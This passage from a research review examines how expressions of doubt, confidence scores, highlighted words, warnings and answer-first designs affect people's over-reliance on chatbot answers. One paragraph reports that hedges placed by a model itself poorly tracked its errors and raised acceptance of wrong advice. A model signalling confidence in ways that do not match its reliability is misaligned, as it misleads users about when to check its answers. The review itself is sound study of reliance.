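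The changes for impersonal doubt were not significant, but neither were the differences between the two kinds of doubt. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that first-person wording works better. Within the impersonal group, people agreed with clearly fewer of the answers that expressed doubt (70.9%) than of those that did not (84.7%). The second figure is also a little higher than the 80.9% in the group that never saw doubt. People may have taken the absence of doubt as a sign that an answer was reliable, although the researchers did not test this.

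Expressions of doubt also led to some checking. People who saw doubt expressed in the first person reported searching the internet for 34.1% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23.0% of the others. But they were less willing to use the system in future, rating their willingness at 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 among people who saw no doubt. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to avoid such wording.

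The researchers added the expressions of doubt themselves, so the experiment shows how people react to doubt but not whether a chatbot expresses it in the right places. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests that placement matters. In a task where people judged an AI's advice about moves on a board, hedged advice reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 20.7 percentage points (p = .049) and helped people tell good moves from bad ones. When the advice was "self-hedged" instead, people accepted wrong moves 13.8 percentage points more often and were significantly worse at telling good moves from bad. If the model itself decided where to hedge, as the label suggests, its hedges were a poor guide to its errors. A user who holds the person theory may overlook this, because a friend who says "I'm not sure" usually knows that they are unsure.

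### Confidence scores and highlighted words

Numbers and colours can convey uncertainty more precisely than phrases. A well-calibrated score, where 70% of the answers marked "70%" are right, would give users the chance of error they need to decide whether an answer is worth checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three displays that current methods can produce. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. A fourth group saw the same answers with no uncertainty display.

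The first display was a bar showing the model's own estimate of its uncertainty about the whole answer. The second was a diagram of the claims for and against the answer, with a score for each. In the third, words had a red background that was darker where the model was less certain. Its formula for each word was

uncertainty = 1 − exp(average of log p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token in the word. For example, a word made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would have an uncertainty of about 29%.

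The red words increased people's agreement with the AI. The bar and the diagram did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. The diagram also led people to do less outside checking, such as searching the internet or opening the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

Highlighting may have increased agreement because the unmarked words looked verified. But the formula measures uncertainty about the next token, which may have little to do with the facts. If "big" and "large" are about equally probable, the chosen word will be red even in a true sentence, while a false date will stay unmarked if the model gives it a high probability.

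The three displays used different ways of estimating uncertainty, so the results can't show that the level of detail alone caused the differences. Villavicencio and colleagues also deliberately did not select answers with good estimates, and current methods often assign high confidence to wrong answers. Better estimates could still help. Steyvers and colleagues found that the models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people did.

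Li and Aral tested highlighting statements in green if a Google search had found similar content, and in orange if it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, and trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colours. If people saw the two versions about equally often, using both colours hardly changed trust compared with no highlighting.

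People also spent about five seconds less on each page with highlighting. Together with the diagram's effect on checking, this suggests that people may rely on a display of uncertainty instead of checking the answer. People who hold the oracle theory may be especially likely to treat a confidence score as final.

### Warnings under every answer

General warnings are easy to add, and the major chatbots already display them. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested one on 419 Americans, who each rated the accuracy of 18 answers from 1 to 5. Six answers were accurate, six had subtle fabrications and six had blatant ones. For example, the Sun seen from space was white in the accurate answer, pale violet in the subtle fabrication and neon green in the blatant one. For about half of the participants, each answer came with a warning that it might contain "inaccurate information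 about people, places, or facts".

| Average accuracy rating | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle fabrications | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatant fabrications | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered belief in fabrications without lowering belief in accurate answers. People became better at telling the two apart, perhaps because they compared the answers more carefully with what they already knew. But the effect was small, and it was largest for blatant fabrications, which people already doubted. Even with the warning, the average rating for subtle fabrications stayed above the midpoint of the scale.

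*To Rely or Not to Rely?*, by Bo, Wan and Anderson, reports less encouraging results from an experiment with 400 people. A disclaimer and two other measures reduced over-reliance on a language model's advice but generally did not improve appropriate reliance (accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice). The tasks involved logic and estimation, so participants may have had less knowledge to check the advice against than those in Nahar and colleagues' experiment.

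It is unknown whether a warning keeps working when people see it every day. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study typically finished in about 16 minutes, and two-thirds of the answers they saw contained fabrications, so they would soon have seen that the warning was justified. In ordinary use, people may see a warning under dozens of answers without noticing an error.

Li and Aral's experiment suggests that people may get used to a signal quickly. At first, participants who saw references spent longer on each page and clicked more than those who didn't. These differences shrank as participants worked through the nine summaries, and the whole experiment took only about 14 minutes on average. Participants were reacting to links, so this is only indirect evidence about warnings.

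A warning that appeared only beside doubtful answers would be more informative. Suppose that 10% of answers are wrong, and that a warning appears beside 60% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones. About 31% of the answers with a warning would be wrong, compared with 5% of those without one. Users could check the answers with warnings first, but if they checked only those, they would miss four of every ten errors.

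### Answering first, waiting and reading the reasoning

Designers can also change when people see an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing", meaning designs that make people think before relying on a system's advice. Using an AI that was not a chatbot, they had some people decide before seeing its advice, others wait for it and others ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

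Answering first does not prevent over-reliance on current systems. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians always answered first but still abandoned some of their right answers when CORA was wrong. They might have done worse without answering first, but the study had no group that skipped this step.

Writing down an answer before seeing the chatbot's should help most when people know enough to form one. Someone who needs a reference has nothing useful to write down, and a wrong first guess could make a fabrication that matches it more convincing. The interface could instead ask these users which source would settle the question before showing the answer, but this is untested.

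Waiting has a similar limit, because extra time helps only if people can use it to judge the answer. The Estonian pupils who took longer over ChatGPT's correct answers also rejected more of them.

Displayed reasoning makes some errors visible, such as the negative weight in ChatGPT's working on one of the pupils' puzzles, but it may not show how the model reached its answer. In Kim and colleagues' preliminary study, nine of the 16 participants thought that ChatGPT's responses explained, at least partly, how it had arrived at them. Some thought so because it answered maths questions step by step. Someone with the person theory would naturally interpret the steps this way, because people who show their working are usually describing what they did.

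There is limited evidence on whether showing a model's reasoning helps users. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an experiment by He and colleagues in which showing people the steps of a language model's work made them more critical, but also increased their mental load and did not improve the joint performance of person and AI. A display could instead highlight the steps that users can test, such as a calculation or a claim with a source.

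### The signals compared

The table combines these results with those from earlier experiments. The entries in its last column are inferences from each theory, because the experiments did not measure how participants' folk theories affected their responses to the signals.

| Signal | Effect on over-reliance | Effect on under-reliance | Strength of evidence | Folk theory that may lead users to misread it |
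|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the answer | Increases it | Reduces it | Fairly strong: several experiments found greater acceptance or confidence | Oracle theory: detail looks like authority |
| Relevant, working links | Reduce it | May reduce it slightly | Moderate: one large experiment, in which few people opened links | Look-up theory: a link looks like the origin of the answer |
| Faulty links | May increase it | Unknown | Weak: the experiments measured trust, not acceptance | Look-up theory: a citation looks like a stored record |
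| Visible contradiction | Reduces it | Unknown | Weak to moderate: the clearest comparison used three questions | Person theory: a contradiction looks like a slip of the tongue |
| Expression of doubt | Reduces it | Little change in one experiment | Moderate for doubt added by researchers, weak for a model's own | Person theory: doubt sounds like self-knowledge |
| Confidence score for the whole answer | No clear effect | Unknown | Weak: one experiment with imperfect scores | Oracle theory: the score looks like a verdict |
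| Highlighted uncertain words | May increase it | Unknown | Weak: one experiment found more agreement, another less trust | Look-up theory: unmarked words look like verified facts |
| General warning | Probably reduces it a little | Little change in belief in accurate answers | Moderate within one session, none for daily use | Look-up theory: the warning seems to apply only to obscure topics |
| Answering first or waiting | Reduces it with other AI systems | Unclear | Moderate for those systems, weak for chatbots | Oracle theory: any disagreement looks like the user's mistake |
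| Displayed reasoning | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: few direct tests | Person theory: the steps look like a record of thought |
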